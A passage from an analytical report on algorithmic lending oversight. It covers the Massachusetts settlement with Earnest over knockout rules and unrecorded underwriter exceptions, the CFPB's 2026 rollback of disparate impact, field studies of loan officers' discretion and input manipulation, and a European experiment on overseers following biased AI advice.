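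The terms are in the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement that the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accepted instead of suing. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of state or federal law. It said it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. No court tested the evidence, so the account of Earnest's underwriting below is the state's.

### Two screens and a score

Earnest's automated process generally had three stages, with different models at different times:

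1. "Prescreen decline," which used knockout rules, meaning policy rules that refuse an applicant automatically.
2. "Quick decline" or "quick score," which also used knockout rules.
3. "Risk score."

The models produced a score that recommended whether to approve the applicant and at what interest rate. An underwriter could then override the recommendation.

One disputed variable in Earnest's refinancing model was the cohort default rate, a federal measure of how often a school's borrowers default. Until September 13, 2017, applicants could lose points because of how other people from their school had repaid. The state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest's staff had chosen the model's variables and weights on the hypothesis that they would predict default. The company would have had a much better defense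 if it had shown that the school's rate still predicted default after accounting for the applicant's own finances. The state alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking this.

The disputed knockout rule refused every noncitizen without at least a green card (permanent residence). Earnest used it until June 30, 2023, to screen people out before they could submit a full application. The state alleged that the rule risked unequal outcomes by national origin. A lender might have trouble collecting from a borrower who has to leave the country, but the rule treated a doctor with years left on her visa the same as someone whose visa was about to expire, without considering either person's ability to repay.

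Knockout rules apply to everyone in the same way, unlike the judgments of 40 loan officers, but nobody sees the applicants they wrongly exclude. Files rejected under the green card rule never reached an underwriter who could override it, so an override log would contain no record of the problem.

### What underwriters could change

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, the same kind of senior control that Deposit Guaranty's new owner introduced. In practice, according to the state, Earnest's underwriters could override the model themselves until 2018.

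The policy covered only who could approve an exception. The state alleged that Earnest had no written policy on how to decide exceptions and no practice for recording them. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no guidance on how to balance them. Two underwriters following the list could disagree about an applicant with a high salary and a short credit history because they weighed those factors differently.

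Earnest's underwriters based some of their judgments on a theory that certain degrees and jobs predict a high income. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone at a top law firm even if the score indicated a higher rate. The theory is plausible, since recent graduates have short credit records and their future income matters a lot. But if Earnest did not record its exceptions, it could not check whether the lawyers who got better terms repaid any better than their scores predicted.

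In internal messages, underwriters were unsure whether to approve an application, worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments, and discussed individual underwriters' biases. The state did not specify those biases, which could have been racial or something else, such as a preference for lawyers.

The state alleged that in "some instances" two applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. It did not allege that these differences followed race, and it published no override rates. This is much weaker evidence of discrimination than the Department of Justice had against Deposit Guaranty. But the state's claim did not depend on showing discrimination, because the state alleged that the uncontrolled discretion was itself unfair or deceptive under Chapter 93A, the Massachusetts consumer protection law, though a court might not have agreed.

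Underwriters who can adjust a loan's price can also make overrides that the usual override rates miss. Suppose two people each refinance $60,000 over ten years, and the model recommends 6% for both. If an underwriter lowers one rate to 5%, the other borrower pays about $30 more a month, or roughly $3,570 over the life of the loan. The OCC's old formulas would count no overrides, because both applicants passed the cutoff and got a loan.

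### Offsetting or reinforcing the model

Manual adjustments could move an applicant above or below the approval threshold, so they could reduce or increase the effect of the school's default rate. In this invented example, the cutoff is 650 and two applicants have identical finances but went to different schools.

| | Graduate of a high-default school | Graduate of a low-default school | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
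| Score before counting the school | 655 | 655 | 0 |
| Model's score | 640 | 660 | 20 |
| If an underwriter adds 15 points for the first graduate's steady job | 655 | 660 | 5 |
| If an underwriter instead adds 15 points for the second graduate's prestigious employer | 640 | 675 | 35 |

With the adjustment for a steady job, both applicants get a loan. Approving the applicant at 640 is a low-side override, so it would appear in a log. The adjustment for a prestigious employer widens the gap, but the lender still follows the model's recommendations, refusing the applicant at 640 and approving the one above the cutoff. A log limited to approvals and refusals would therefore include the adjustment that helped the disadvantaged applicant but omit the one that made the disparity worse.

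Human judgment can also influence lending decisions after the overrides stop. Earnest began making new student loans in 2019, after the period in which underwriters could freely override the refinancing model. The state alleged that Earnest designed the model for the new loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If those decisions included favors for law-firm employees, the new model could learn to favor them too. Approving such an applicant would then match the model's score, so it would not count as an override.

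The 2011 federal guidance on models had also encouraged banks to learn from overrides, specifically those that improved performance. A lender needs repayment records to identify them. It has none when it starts a new product, so it may be tempted to use its old decisions instead, but a model that copies those decisions will also copy the mistakes in them.

Testing might have caught some of this, but the state alleged that Earnest did not test its models or their components for disparate impact, or individual underwriting decisions for discrimination. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new underwriting criterion met the company's fair-lending rules. According to the state, the officer never received any.

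### Would the settlement produce an override log?

Earnest agreed to stop using the green card rule and to keep the cohort default rate and school rank out of its models. It also accepted a long list of continuing duties.

| Area | What Earnest must do | Value for an audit of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set up an oversight team for its algorithms, and let staff report concerns about bias without repercussions | Underwriters have somewhere to report a suspicious pattern |
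| Models | Test them every year and after events such as an update, and keep an inventory of their data, settings and dates of use | An auditor can identify the model that an underwriter overrode |
| Knockout rules | Test them every year, record their thresholds and dates of use, and put one person in charge | An auditor can separate refusals by rule from refusals by a person |
| Underwriters | Train them, assess their decisions every year, control overrides of scores and prices, and document every judgmental decision | The files should show what the underwriter did |
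| Data on each application | Keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, the decision, the price and any later default | An auditor can find overrides and see how the resulting loans performed |
| Reporting | Review compliance, correct any failings, report to the state, and then report annually for three more years | The state can ask for the underlying data on Massachusetts customers |

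Together, the duties on underwriters and application data would produce most of the records a usable log needs. An analyst could compare each prediction with the final decision and price to find the law-firm discounts and the approvals below the cutoff. Because Earnest must keep data on every application, the analyst could also find applicants with similar scores who did not get an exception.

Earnest is not explicitly required to record who made an override, when, or why. A note that reads "approved, strong applicant" might count as documentation. The state also alleged that Earnest gave applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal, partly because staff had to choose from a menu that lacked some of the real reasons. An override log that used the same menu would also record inaccurate reasons.

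Another gap is that the definition of judgmental underwriting excludes staff who only verify income or documents. If an employee wrongly rejects a pay slip and the model then refuses the applicant for low income, the refusal matches the score and involves no "judgmental" decision.

The agreement also leaves unclear whether underwriters may still favor applicants from prestigious schools. It bans the use of school rank in "models or processes," but only as an input, which it defines as a feature that models use. The ban may therefore not cover an underwriter's own preference for such schools, though Earnest must still prevent overrides that break discrimination law.

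Unlike Deposit Guaranty, Earnest did not have to cap its overrides or give every refusal a second review. It must keep documentation of decisions for at least four years, which may be too short for student loans because a student who borrows in her first year and starts paying after graduation may have no repayment history by then.

Earnest's first compliance report was due within 330 days of the agreement's filing, or by about June 2026 if the state filed the agreement when it announced the settlement. The reports go to the attorney general, and the agreement does not require anyone to publish them. The $2.5 million went to the state, which may use it to compensate applicants but does not have to.

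### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule rejecting disparate impact, one of the legal theories behind the settlement. The agency had proposed removing this theory, also called the "effects test," from Regulation B in November 2025, following an executive order against disparate-impact liability. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

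The dispute is mainly about how to read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The CFPB argues that a statute allows disparate-impact claims when it refers to the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act does this by forbidding people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, but the credit act has no such phrase. When the Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into Regulation B in the 1970s, it relied on congressional committee reports, which the CFPB thinks cannot make up for the missing words.

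Opponents point out that the Supreme Court has also allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on real-estate lending, a section that has no language about effects either. The CFPB replies that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that the credit act has no similar provision. Opponents also cite the credit act's rule on punitive damages, under which courts consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB reads the rule as distinguishing between degrees of intent.

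The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB says that two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two have assumed so, but that none of them analyzed the text closely. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the issue will probably reach the Supreme Court, and the CFPB may well win there.

The rule is in force for now. *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reported on November 12 that the CFPB had asked the judge to uphold it in the Washington case brought by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from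 one of the groups representing them. Those plaintiffs also argue that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue the rule, according to *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (The Legal 500, 2026). Neither court appears to have ruled by December.

The CFPB closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact, according to The Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission announced in August 2026 that it would no longer pursue disparate impact claims, while 14 state attorneys general reaffirmed their commitment to pursuing them, according to The Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026).

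### What remains for states and for claims about overrides

Only some of Massachusetts's claims against Earnest depend on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The state alleged that using the cohort default rate violated that act and therefore state law, and separately that it was discriminatory and unfair under state law itself. If the CFPB is right, the first argument fails, but the second does not depend on the federal act. The same is true of the green card rule. The claim about underwriters' unrecorded exceptions relied only on state law, so the federal change does not affect it.

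State law matters especially for student loans because the Fair Housing Act does not cover them. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) says the attorney general had warned in April 2024 that existing state consumer protection and discrimination laws apply to algorithmic decisions. But applicants in states with weaker laws, or with an attorney general with other priorities, may have little protection against a neutral rule that causes unjustified harm.

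They can still sue under the federal act for disparate treatment. Under the new commentary to Regulation B, quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), neutral criteria remain unlawful if a lender designs or applies them as intentional proxies for a protected trait. Such intent would be hard to prove for the cohort default rate, because a lender can say it was trying to predict default.

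Overrides are more promising evidence because a pattern of exceptions that favored white applicants over equally qualified Black applicants would support a disparate treatment claim without an effects test. Lawyers usually reserve the term "direct evidence" for something more explicit, such as a message in which an underwriter mentions an applicant's race. Earnest's internal chats might have been a better place to look for such a message than any log.

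One industry commenter told the CFPB that lenders would remain liable if they applied a neutral policy inconsistently on a prohibited basis. Another wanted the agency to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment. If courts take that view, a plaintiff will need individual applicants' files, including those of similar applicants who received no exception.

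## Field trials of loan officers' discretion

Earnest's underwriters thought they could judge a young lawyer's prospects better than the score could, but the company kept no records that could show whether they were right. Researchers have used real loans at other lenders to test whether this kind of confidence is justified. In some studies, officers with more discretion had customers who paid more reliably, but in others, officers used what discretion they had to get bad loans past the model.

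### A slider for changing the credit limit

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports the most direct test. It covered 428 companies that supply goods to other businesses on credit. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that pools its members' payment records. The platform's machine-learning model scored each customer from 0 to 100 on its estimated likelihood of paying on time and recommended a credit limit.

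The suppliers' credit staff had only some freedom to depart from that limit. Most employers wanted a Credit2B report on file before approving a loan, and some required staff to follow it strictly. Costello and colleagues designed an on-screen slider that started at the recommended limit and let the user raise or lower it. Users were instructed to move it if they had expertise or private information about the customer. On November 30, 2018, Credit2B released the slider to about half of the suppliers, chosen at random. Neither group knew about the experiment.

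Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so the researchers inferred them from the gap between the recommended limit and the amount lent. Before the trial, this gap averaged about 51% in both groups. It then grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than in the control group. Since the control group also departed from the model quite often, the trial compares more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with the model's.

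Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and shifted credit toward customers with lower scores. They did not lend noticeably more in total.

### Which customers the suppliers judged better

Over the next two months, customers of suppliers with the slider improved their payments more than customers of other suppliers. The table gives the difference between the two groups. Late payment is the share of a balance that went from current to up to 30 days overdue. The last column uses scores from the credit bureau Experian, which also run from 0 to 100 and do not use Credit2B's lending data.

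| Customers | Late payment, percentage points | Experian score, points |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0 | +2.8 |
| Private companies without social media accounts | −17.8 | +3.9 |
| Private companies with social media accounts | −4.5 (not significant) | +1.0 (not significant) |
| Companies with publicly traded shares | −1.3 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Customers with few suppliers | −5.1 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) |
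| Customers with many suppliers | +24.9 (significant only at the 10% level) | −0.8 (not significant) |

The slider helped most with private companies that had no social media accounts. A model can use a large company's financial statements, and perhaps a smaller company's online posts. When neither is available, a supplier's credit manager may have information that the model lacks. Some suppliers uploaded their staff's comments to the platform, and one read, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Staff had commented on 17.9% of the loans that differed a lot from the recommended limit, but on only 6.2% of those that differed a little. This is consistent with staff using private information, although staff who often talk to a customer may also be influenced by liking him.

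Customers with many suppliers seem to have paid later when their supplier had the slider. Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers accepted more risk from these customers to win their business. Orders probably rose, but the estimate of how much is imprecise. The paper reports a 68% increase, but the 0.68 is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to orders nearly doubling, and the 95% range for the increase runs from about 4% to 270%.

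The split by number of suppliers is also hard to reconcile with the overall result, since effects of −5.1 and +24.9 should not average to −13.0. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), says in its summary only that the slider's effects were more pronounced in competitive markets.

An improvement of 13 points in two months is surprisingly large, and the researchers had not registered in advance which types of customer they would compare. The result for private companies without social media is the most believable, because it appears in late payments, debts sent to collection agencies and both credit scores. A separate statistical search for the customers whose limits the slider changed most also picked out private companies with little or no social media.

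### Credit committees in Colombia

Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, studied the opposite change, in which a lender that relied on people began to use a score. BancaMia, a Colombian bank, makes loans that average less than $1,300 to very small businesses without audited accounts. A loan officer visits the business to collect its financial figures. For a small restaurant, this can mean counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal.

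The officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then meet as a credit committee. If they cannot agree, they refer the application to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information. Both options are expensive. A regional manager's basic salary is four to eight times an officer's, and each supervises 15 to 80 offices.

The trial lasted four months and covered eight branches. As each committee began to discuss an application, a research assistant used a random number generator to assign it to one of three groups:

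- For 335 applications, the committee decided without a score.
- For 563, it saw the score from the start.
- For 523, it made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change its mind.

The score estimated default risk, with higher scores indicating greater risk. It used only information already in the application file.

Without a score, committees reached a decision on 89% of applications. Scores raised that share by 4.6 percentage points, which cut the number of undecided cases by about 42%. Referrals to regional managers fell from 4.8% of applications to 2.5%, and requests for more information fell from 6.3% to 4.5%. Committees spent about 45 seconds longer on each application than the usual 4.7 minutes. The scores had the greatest effect on applications for larger loans, which committees found hardest to decide.

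Most of the change happened before committees saw the score. In the third group, the share of applications decided rose by 3.9 percentage points at the provisional stage and by 5.2 points overall. Committees almost never reversed a provisional decision, so they learned little from the score that they had not already worked out. Knowing that they were about to see it made them more willing to decide. Paravisini and Schoar could not establish why, but they suggest that committee members worry about their reputations and that a score makes a decision easier to defend.

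The evidence that decisions improved is weaker. The randomized comparison showed no clear change in loan size or defaults. But committees seem to have learned to guess the score, since the control group's decision rate caught up with the others' by the third month. Paravisini and Schoar therefore also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones outside the trial. Default rates were 1.2 percentage points lower in the trial branches, from a baseline of 9.5%, and returns on loans were 1.5 points higher. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, and the branches were not randomly assigned.

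No branch lent by the score alone, so the trial cannot show whether the committees improved on the score. But it does support asking reviewers for a provisional decision before they see the score. This took no statistically significant extra time compared with showing the score from the start, and it would give an auditor a record of the reviewer's initial judgment.

### Officers who changed the inputs

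A bank that distrusts its officers' judgment can forbid overrides. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank that did this for consumer loans. Their data cover 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010. Officers typed in the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than the cutoff, the system refused the application, but the officer could change the details and ask for a new rating.

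On May 4, 2009, when the cutoff was 11, one officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan. The applicant had a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000. After the system refused it, the officer raised the income figure to €1,950 and cut the debt figure by more than half.

| Attempt | Debts entered | Result | Kept in the bank's official systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €23,000 | Rating of 12, automatic refusal | No |
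| 2 | €10,000 | Rating of 11, eligible | No |
| 3 | €19,000 | Below the required standard | No |
| 4 | €10,000 | Eligible, and the officer made the loan | Yes |

The final decision agreed with the final rating, so an override log would have no entry for this loan. The bank's whole override log would be empty, and a manager could take that as proof of discipline. The official systems kept only the last attempt for each application and deleted about 200,000 of the 442,255 attempts. Berg and colleagues could study the deleted attempts only because one risk-management system had archived them, generally without the officers' knowledge.

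The deleted attempts also distort any later check on the model. If this borrower defaults, the bank will count the default among applicants rated 11. With enough loans like this, an analyst would conclude that the model underestimates the risk of such applicants, even though the error is in the data.

Some second attempts are innocent, of course, because an officer who notices a typing error should correct it. Berg and colleagues found three signs that many were not:

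- When the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the jump in repeated attempts moved to the new cutoff.
- Loans with more attempts defaulted more often. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts went with a default rate 10% to 15% higher, after accounting for differences between loans, customers and officers.
- Default rates were higher when officers made their attempts in quick succession, and when they had reduced the applicant's costs or debts.

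The change in the cutoff is especially informative because the officers' sales targets stayed the same. An applicant rated 12 could get a loan without help in December but could not get one in January.

Legitimate discretion can disappear from the records in the same way. When a supplier moved the Credit2B slider, the credit report changed to show the new limit. The file would then contain a loan that matched the recommendation, even if a credit manager had doubled the limit because of something a customer said on the phone.

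A lender can close part of this gap by saving every attempt, with the time, the user, and the old and new value of each field. It can then measure overrides against the first complete attempt. The €4,000 loan would count as an override of a refusal, and the lender could investigate the change in debts. But officers who know about the record could enter €10,000 the first time. To catch that, someone has to compare the figures with the applicant's documents. The European bank checked a random sample of files, but this evidently did not deter its officers enough.

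### Pay and responsibility for bad loans

The European bank paid its officers a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. Another department took over each loan once it was made. Managers also ranked officers against each other at least once a week. In the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues estimate that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers who were behind did more of it toward the end of the year.

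Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a lender that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and default rates rose by 28%. About one loan in ten was likely to lose money. The officers' recommendations had more influence on approvals under the new system but contained no more information than before, so a lender could easily mistake that influence for better judgment.

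Officers may do better when a decision is clearly their own. In 2002 and 2003, many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that a bank's internal ratings then became better predictors of how loans turned out. The reform was not a randomized trial, but the result suggests that people put more effort into a rating when they will have to act on it.

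At BancaMia, by contrast, committee members received the same bonus whether they or the regional manager approved a loan. The bonus also depended on repayment, so they had a reason to care about defaults but little reason to make difficult decisions themselves. The suppliers in the slider trial lost their own money when a customer failed to pay. Costello and colleagues could not observe how the suppliers paid individual staff, so it is uncertain how strongly those staff felt the loss.

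A second reviewer can make up for a loan officer's poor incentives. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank where riskier applications needed approval from a risk manager as well as a loan officer. He compared applications on either side of the threshold for this extra approval and found that requiring it cut default rates by more than 50%. The risk managers' job was to stop bad loans, and default rates don't measure how many good applicants they turned away. The result is therefore weak support for a senior review of refusals, which is meant to catch good applicants who were wrongly refused.

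A second review can also change what the first person writes down. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) found that loan officers in small-business lending proposed inflated ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. The credit officers expected this and reversed part of the inflation. At such a bank, a credit officer may also lower an honest rating, which hurts the applicant. A log of changes to the proposed rating would be misleading too. If a loan officer inflates a rating by two grades and the credit officer lowers it by one, the log would list only the correction as an override.

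### What the officer knows

*Rise of the Machines* reports the experiment in which software made more profit than people at one of the ten largest American car lenders. According to MeridianLink, which sells lending software, the experiment covered 2 million applications in 40 states. People did worst on the risky and complex loans. This seems to contradict the slider trial, where discretion helped most with customers the model had little data on.

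The difference may come from what the officers knew. A supplier sees a customer's orders, sometimes visits its premises and hears industry gossip. A car lender's credit analyst deals with a dealership that wants to make the sale, and rarely knows much that the software could not have used.

*Rise of the Machines* itself notes that people may add value when credit files are thin. That depends on whether the reviewer can find out something new. If an analyst has only the short credit history that the software already used, the decision is still a guess. An officer who visits the business or phones the employer has a better chance of being right.

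New evidence may come from a lender in Zhejiang, China. According to slides for *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, experts made the lender's decisions from 2016 to 2020, an AI model made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have made them with the AI model's help since then. In the paper, Chen, Cheng and colleagues study what the officers add in the third phase. A simple comparison of the three phases would be risky because the pandemic and the economy also changed how well small businesses could repay.

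### Time and attention

Workload also matters, because private information is of little use to staff who have no time to consider it. The average supplier in the slider trial had more than 7,000 customers, so its staff could not have reviewed each one closely every month. The slider let them accept the model's limit for most customers and focus on the few they knew something about. BancaMia's committees had less than five minutes per application, and the score seems to have helped them focus on the hard ones.

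Officers at the European bank handled an average of only 43 loan applications each in about two years, so lack of time does not explain why they changed the figures, and giving them fewer applications would hardly have stopped them.

Officers with enough time may still accept a recommendation without much thought. Tian Lu, who teaches information systems at Arizona State University, studied this in *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan evaluations. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. A lender could easily try this, for example by asking officers to write down one reason a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it. There seems to be no comparable field trial yet in which a language model advises officers and can respond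 to their objections.

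## The European Commission's experiment on overseers and biased advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Either can defeat human review of a credit score, because an officer with automation bias lets a biased score through, while an officer with algorithm aversion may override a fair score based on their own prejudice.

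The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that the professionals followed openly discriminatory advice as often as fair advice, and didn't follow either very often.

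### The lending and hiring tasks

In February 2023, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. For the lending task, each decided how much to repay, from 0 to 300 points, on a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300. On average they repaid 108. For the hiring task, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and got an average of 61 sums right.

The researchers then trained a fair and a discriminatory model for each task to predict which applicants would do well. All the models used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality. They favored men strongly and Germans slightly. They were also more accurate than the fair models, at 91.7% against 84.5% for lending and 91.3% against 84.5% for hiring.

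That summer, 460 of the professionals made their choices without advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a discriminatory one. The 705 who worked in banking did the lending task. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In most pairs, the applicants differed in either gender or nationality.

The advice consisted of a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with a discriminatory model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. All participants were free to ignore the grades.

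A banker earned the amount repaid by one of the applicants they chose, converted at €4.30 per 100 points. A recruiter earned 4 points for each correct sum, minus a wage of 100 points. According to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, these payments averaged €4.40 for bankers and €6.00 for recruiters.

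To measure discrimination, the researchers estimated how often professionals chose, for example, a woman over a man with the same age group, education, income and interview score. A result of 50% would mean that gender made no difference.

### How often professionals followed the advice

Even when two applicants' overall grades were furthest apart, professionals chose the better-graded one, as advised, only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

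EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, first reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice." Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stresses instead that overseers were as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both statements are correct, but the later one makes automation bias sound stronger than it was.

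The equal rates are weak evidence that professionals cannot recognize biased advice, because people who hardly use any advice have few chances to treat good and bad advice differently. More worryingly, participants rated the discriminatory models no less fair than the fair ones, even though the researchers had told them about the difference.

### Discrimination with and without advice

Professionals who decided alone chose a woman over a comparable man about 54% of the time. The regression results also imply that Germans chose an Italian over a comparable German about 44% of the time, while Italians did so about 51% of the time. These figures combine both tasks. Bankers who decided alone did not discriminate by gender or nationality, so the pattern came mainly from the recruiters.

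The advice had little influence, but it did change who was chosen. Professionals advised by a discriminatory model were less likely to choose Italians. The model's bias toward men offset the professionals' preference for women, so overall the choices became more equal by gender. A bank that looked only at approval rates by gender could therefore mistake a biased model for an improvement. According to the report's summary, the discriminatory AI introduced a bias against women, but the detailed results show this only among male professionals.

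The fair models also reduced the preference for women, but they did not change German professionals' bias against Italians.

Before making any choices, the professionals had said which kinds of applicants they preferred. Those who expressed a stronger preference for women or Italians were more likely to choose them. The researchers wanted to know whether a fair AI might help people act on such preferences more precisely. Suppose a banker will lend to a woman over a man only if he expects her to repay at least 20 points more. She would repay 120 points and the man 110. Without AI, the banker might wrongly estimate 130 and 100 and lend to her. With accurate estimates from a model, he would choose the man. Gaudeul and colleagues found no consistent sign of this effect. The professionals' preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

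The professionals were also poor at choosing applicants who performed well.

| Average result | Decided alone | Fair model | Discriminatory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants whom bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants whom the model recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: correct sums by the applicants whom recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
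| Hiring: correct sums by the applicants whom the model recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and the advice did not help. They would have done better by following the model, although the table may exaggerate the benefit because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants and did not test them on a separate group.

### What the interviews added

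The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held two workshops with seven of them, all Italian. These were volunteers, so their views may not be typical, but they help explain why people might accept biased advice. Several put their employer's policy ahead of their own view of fairness. One asked whether the decision should serve the candidate or the bank, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

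Interviewees also wanted information that the experiment left out, such as a full résumé. They thought they could judge an applicant's particular circumstances better than AI could, especially from a conversation. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

The grades for each characteristic were meant to explain the advice, but they led some interviewees to believe that the AI considered each characteristic separately. In fact, the models could combine them in complex ways. Everyone who received advice also received the grades, so the experiment cannot show whether the grades made decisions better or worse.

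### From an online task to a bank

Several features of the lending task make it a poor imitation of a bank officer's work. Applicants always had 300 points to repay from, so the bankers had to predict generosity rather than ability to pay, and their experience with debts and incomes would be of little help. The bankers also had little reason to try hard, because following the discriminatory model would have earned them about 10 more points on average, or 43 cents.

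HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgment is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. The experiment cannot test that claim because the professionals had no information that the model lacked, whereas a bank officer with a full file can check a pay slip or phone an employer.

But loan officers with a supervisor and a career to consider may be more reluctant to override. One interviewee explained that staff could depart from an AI's recommendation if they had a good justification, such as a conversation with the customer. Agreeing with the score needs no such justification. The BancaMia trial also suggested that a score makes a decision easier to defend. Bank officers could therefore follow advice much more than 55% of the time, so this experiment is a poor guide to their automation bias.

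Bias would also be harder to notice at a bank. The experiment displayed a grade for gender, whereas a real score is more likely to disadvantage a group through a factor such as the average age of its members' accounts. Warning reviewers about bias does not by itself make them correct it, and this is probably the finding that applies best to banks.

Earlier experiments had less realistic participants. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The NeurIPS abstract for a talk on their research, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, describes experiments on lending and on releasing defendants before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk assessment showed additional bias and became more risk-averse.

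If loan officers reacted the same way, simply showing them a risk estimate could lead them to refuse more applicants in the review band. Many of these refusals would not appear in an override log.

### Why the override rate is ambiguous

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organizations document and monitor overrides and require an explanation for each one. This would help to find officers who replace fair advice with their own prejudices, but not those who accept bad advice. The researchers also recommend monitoring the outcomes of all decisions made with AI, which could reveal some cases where officers accepted bad advice.

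A low override rate can mean that the score is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive. Let e be the share of recommendations that a careful reviewer would reverse. Reviewers override a share h of these wrong recommendations and a share f of the correct ones. The override rate is then:

r = eh + (1 − e)f

Two invented lenders can have the same rate for opposite reasons.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
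|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong (e) | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers override (h) | 90% | 10% |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers override (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate (r) | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Files in which a wrong recommendation takes effect | 0.2% | 18% |

The professionals in the experiment rejected 45% of the strongest recommendations without choosing better applicants, so a high override rate does not prove that review is good.

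A lender is unlikely to learn how carefully its reviewers check the score by asking them, so it needs to test what they do. In the experiment, how much participants said they relied on the AI had no significant relation to how often they followed it.

### Planted cases

One way to test reviewers is to plant files with known errors among the real ones. A lender could take a closed application, change the income on the form from €5,200 to €2,500, leave the pay slips as they were, and send the file to a reviewer with its new, lower score. A reviewer who reads the pay slips should notice the mistake.

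The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of h. The lender also needs some closed files without errors to estimate f, because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch every planted error. It can then estimate how often the score is wrong:

e = (r − f) / (h − f)

For lender B, this gives (2.8% − 1%) / (10% − 1%), or 20%. The estimate is unreliable when reviewers catch few errors. If they catch 5 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%. The estimate of e would then range from about 9% to nearly 80%, even if f were known exactly. Lender B would still have learned that its reviewers miss most errors.

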